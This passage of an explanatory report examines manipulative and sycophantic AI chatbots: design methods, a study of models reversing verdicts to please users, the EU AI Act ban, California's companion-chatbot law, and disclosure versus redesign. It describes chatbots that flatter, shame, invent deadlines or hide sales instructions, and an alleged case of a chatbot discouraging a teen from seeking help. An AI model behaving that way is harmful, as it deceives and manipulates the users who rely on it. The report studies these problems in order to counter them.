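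Klenk's approach, "design for non-manipulation", has conceptual, empirical and design stages, which developers repeat until they have concrete requirements. His example is a health assistant that looks at someone's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

At the conceptual stage, developers of an assistant that uses shame to change people's eating habits decide what would make its messages manipulative. If they think manipulation has to be hidden, they might add a notice that the assistant uses shame. If they adopt Klenk's indifference account, they would ask whether the assistant chose shame because it works or because it helps the person see a reason to eat differently. They would then change how it chooses its messages.

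At the empirical stage, they ask users and other affected people what they consider manipulative. Klenk cites research suggesting that people judge the same kind of influence differently in different settings. He warns against treating their answers as final, because a persuasive enough system could convince people that its methods are acceptable.

The design stage turns all this into requirements. Klenk says little about what these would be, but one for a savings chatbot might forbid choosing its wording by sales alone. He wants developers to keep monitoring a system after release, since its behavior can change.

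El-Sayed and colleagues are more specific about the tools. They suggest starting with the mechanisms most likely to damage a person's reasoning, so deception would come before personalization. The table applies their main proposals to a savings chatbot.

| Tool | How a developer might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Pay people to try to provoke scare stories about inflation | Participants may expect persuasion and be on their guard |
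| Instructions | Tell the chatbot to stay neutral and give the relevant facts | They can fail unpredictably, and the reason is hard to find |
| Filters | Block replies that a classifier marks as manipulative | Determined users can fool simple classifiers |
| Training | Penalize manipulative replies | Human raters may miss manipulation, or even like it |
| Inspecting the model's internals | Look for activity that accompanies deception | Large models are very hard to interpret |

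The weakness of training matters most for flattery, because human ratings helped create the problem and more ratings of the same kind won't solve it. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest having other AI systems criticize a reply before people rate it. They also mention a conjecture that training a model to avoid a behavior can make that behavior easier to provoke with the right prompt, but they don't know how far this is true.

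Other proposals concern the interface. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that chatbots can mislead people partly because they are easy to use. Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can start at once, and the smoother the conversation, the easier it is to forget that one is talking to a machine. They therefore suggest adding friction, meaning small obstacles that interrupt the conversation.

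They don't specify these obstacles or test any. A designer could remove the animated dots that imitate someone typing, or make the chatbot wait a day before carrying out a large transfer. But added effort doesn't always help. In the experiment with the animated watchdog, plain alerts had a significant effect, but alerts that required a written answer did not. A pause before an irreversible step seems more promising than a pause before reading the next message, because it gives the saver time to ask somebody else.

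Narwane and colleagues also want auditors to follow interactions over long periods instead of judging screenshots. They cite the lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking help. An auditor who saw only a few supportive messages might miss such a pattern.

### How often models change their minds to please

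Jiang and colleagues recently measured one form of sycophancy. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept those on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they started new conversations in which the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason, and counted how often the model reversed its verdict.

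The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. All eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google had rates of 17.5% or lower. Among the 12 models with a score on a public leaderboard, more capable ones switched less. Models switched most often on education (39%) and on relationships and work (32%), and least often on the environment (7%) and health (13%).

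These differences show that language models need not be heavily sycophantic. They don't show which training methods reduce sycophancy, because the models also differ in size, age and much else. Newer models aren't always less sycophantic. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of all the models, lower than its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The measure has two limits. Jiang and colleagues treat a preference as irrelevant to the verdict, but whether evening classes are a good idea depends partly on whether someone would enjoy them, so some reversals may be reasonable. They also told models not to mention the user or the user's preference, which ruled out open praise. A model could pass this test and still, without that instruction, call a saver's cryptocurrency plan bold and well thought out.

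### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, goes further than the Act's labeling rules because it bans certain systems outright. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces the wording. A regulator who wants to stop a manipulative chatbot has to establish that:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system with subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques."
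2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes people to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to be.

A case must meet all of these conditions to succeed, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. National authorities enforce the ban and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The maximum fine for breaking the labeling rules is less than half of that.

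Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's ban on manipulative AI as applying even when a company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. The Act's preamble also covers people who notice a technique and still can't resist it, so a company can't count on a disclosure to make a manipulative chatbot legal.

The third condition is probably the hardest to prove. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of shopping decisions with a manipulative chatbot and in 28.3% with a neutral one. If the manipulation put nobody off a harmful option, we can estimate how many of those switches it caused:

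(61.4 − 28.3) / 61.4 ≈ 54%

The manipulation is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have caused a given shopper's switch. Since the ban also covers effects on groups, a regulator might be able to rely on an experiment instead of proving what one person would have done without the manipulation.

The chatbot with secret instructions to sell risky investments seems the easiest for a regulator to act against, provided that savers lose enough money for the harm to be significant. An invented Friday deadline is still a deceptive technique even if the firm has disclosed its commission. The agreeable chatbot is much harder to act against, because the regulator would have to show that the praise it gives everyone impaired a particular saver's judgment.

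Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behavior, so it may not cover the saver who needs an urgent operation and can borrow only from the firm behind the chatbot, despite that person's apparent economic vulnerability. A borrower who understands that a loan is terrible but takes it for lack of an alternative may be deciding rationally.

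### The rules on political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900, which *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests as a model for chatbots, relies on information instead of bans. Sponsors must explain how they used personal data to select an audience, so a voter could learn that a party targeted her because of her age and where she lives.

The regulation doesn't yet cover chatbots. If lawmakers extended it to them, they would have to decide how to handle conversations. A journalist can check an advertisement because everyone who sees it sees the same thing, but a chatbot's text is different for each voter, so naming its sponsor wouldn't reveal what each voter had read.

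### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't apply to a fund company's savings adviser.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures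 against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill would have changed the product more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates." It would also have required regular outside audits. The engagement requirement was still in the bill when it reached a committee of the California Assembly, but the enacted law contains neither that requirement nor the audits.

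That duty would very likely have covered companion apps that respond to a goodbye by hinting that there is one more thing to say. Under the law as enacted, an app can keep sending such messages to adults, and may not have to tell them that it is AI if that is already obvious to them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the broader bill, arguing that the duty restricted speech because of its content. American courts allow such restrictions only if the government has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. The group said nobody had shown that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify keeping all users, including adults, from chatbots of this kind. Pediatricians who supported the bill argued that unpredictable rewards can lead to compulsive use, especially among children.

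The Senate committee also explains in its analysis that courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose information. American lawmakers therefore have a legal reason to prefer notices to restrictions, whether or not notices work better. California nonetheless went further for children in September 2026, when the governor signed a set of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

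### Who decides what counts

If companies must keep manipulation out of their chatbots, somebody has to define it. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and two researchers who had worked on the same project agreed only moderately on whether particular replies were manipulative. A company could choose a definition that excludes practices it profits from. It could also train its chatbot to avoid arguments that its managers dislike, and users would never see what was left out. A notice at least lets users make up their own minds.

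This objection also applies to some kinds of exposure. DISARM's tags depend on a list of 17 tactics that somebody chose, and a tag can discredit a fair argument as easily as training can suppress one. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions largely avoids this objection, because whether a firm told its chatbot to sell a fund is a question of fact.

Regulators can also target particular practices without defining manipulation. It is easier to check whether an offer really ends on Friday than to agree on whether a remark puts unfair pressure on a saver. A rule against invented deadlines, undisclosed sponsors and claims that software will be hurt if the user leaves would cover a good deal of manipulation. But companies can find methods that aren't on the list, which is presumably why the drafters of Article 5 chose broader words.

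### Losing persuasion that people want

People often ask or pay to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues give coaching, weight management and learning new skills as examples. They also acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. If developers penalize everything that resembles pressure, an AI coach could recite facts and never encourage anyone.

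Developers can change how a system influences users without changing its goal. An AI coach can keep the evidence and encouragement but drop the shaming. El-Sayed and colleagues also want users to be able to say how much influence they accept, so someone trying to quit smoking could ask for a stricter coach. Klenk leaves open whether such consent makes manipulation acceptable. Consent is at least more convincing when the user can easily withdraw it and the company doesn't earn more by pushing harder.

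Hackenburg and colleagues found that political chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, so removing pressure tactics might make them only slightly less persuasive. A chatbot trained never to frighten or flatter anyone could therefore still move voters a long way toward whatever its sponsor wants. Telling voters about the chatbot's purpose could address that problem in a way that changing its tactics wouldn't.

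Disclosure can cost good causes some of their persuasive power and goodwill as well, so neither approach spares them automatically.

### Whether companies have a reason to change

Jiang and colleagues doubt that developers will eliminate sycophancy, because it keeps users coming back. This is one reason they work on detection. Klenk's approach likewise assumes that somebody wants to build a chatbot that doesn't manipulate, although he thinks regulation could supply the motive.

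Commercial incentives don't all favor agreement. On the leaderboard that Jiang and colleagues used, people vote for the better of two replies, and higher-scoring models reversed their opinions less. Users may like agreement in a single reply and still prefer a model that is right more often. But these votes don't measure how long people stay subscribed, and a companion app may depend on agreement far more than a coding tool does.

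Incentives are also a problem for disclosure, since a firm that profits from hiding its instructions won't publish them voluntarily. Either approach needs someone outside the company to be able to check what the company does.

The effect of a rule also depends on which company it covers, because one company often trains the model and another writes the instructions for a particular product. The developer can reduce flattery in every product built on its model, and can train the model to refuse instructions to hide a sales incentive. A firm that wants to hide one could then switch to a freely available model that follows such instructions, so a rule for developers alone would miss it. If the rule covered only the firms running chatbots, each would have to correct flattery it didn't create.

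### Doing both

Smith and colleagues, who designed one of the most successful disclosures so far, don't want users to be solely responsible for resisting manipulation. They argue that when a user resists, by asking for the other side or telling the chatbot to stop, the chatbot should drop its hidden objective, present competing views or pass the conversation to a system without the same incentive. They would judge a safeguard partly by whether the manipulation stops, not just by whether the user objected.

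The operator of a chatbot built to deceive won't disclose its purpose unless someone forces them to. Disclosure and system changes can support each other. If firms must keep a record of their chatbots' instructions, inspectors can find a secret sales plan without having to spot slanted wording in the chatbot's answers. Users who know what a chatbot is for can report behavior that doesn't fit that purpose.

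This suggests different priorities for the three savings chatbots. The secret seller's main fault is that it conceals the firm's interest, so a binding duty to disclose that interest, with inspections, would remove much of its advantage. The firm that declares its commission has already disclosed its interest, so a ban on invented deadlines would help its customers more than another notice. The agreeable chatbot is mostly for its developer to fix, by measuring how often the model sides with the user and training it to do so less. Users can still ask it to argue against their plans, but they shouldn't have to know in advance that they need to.
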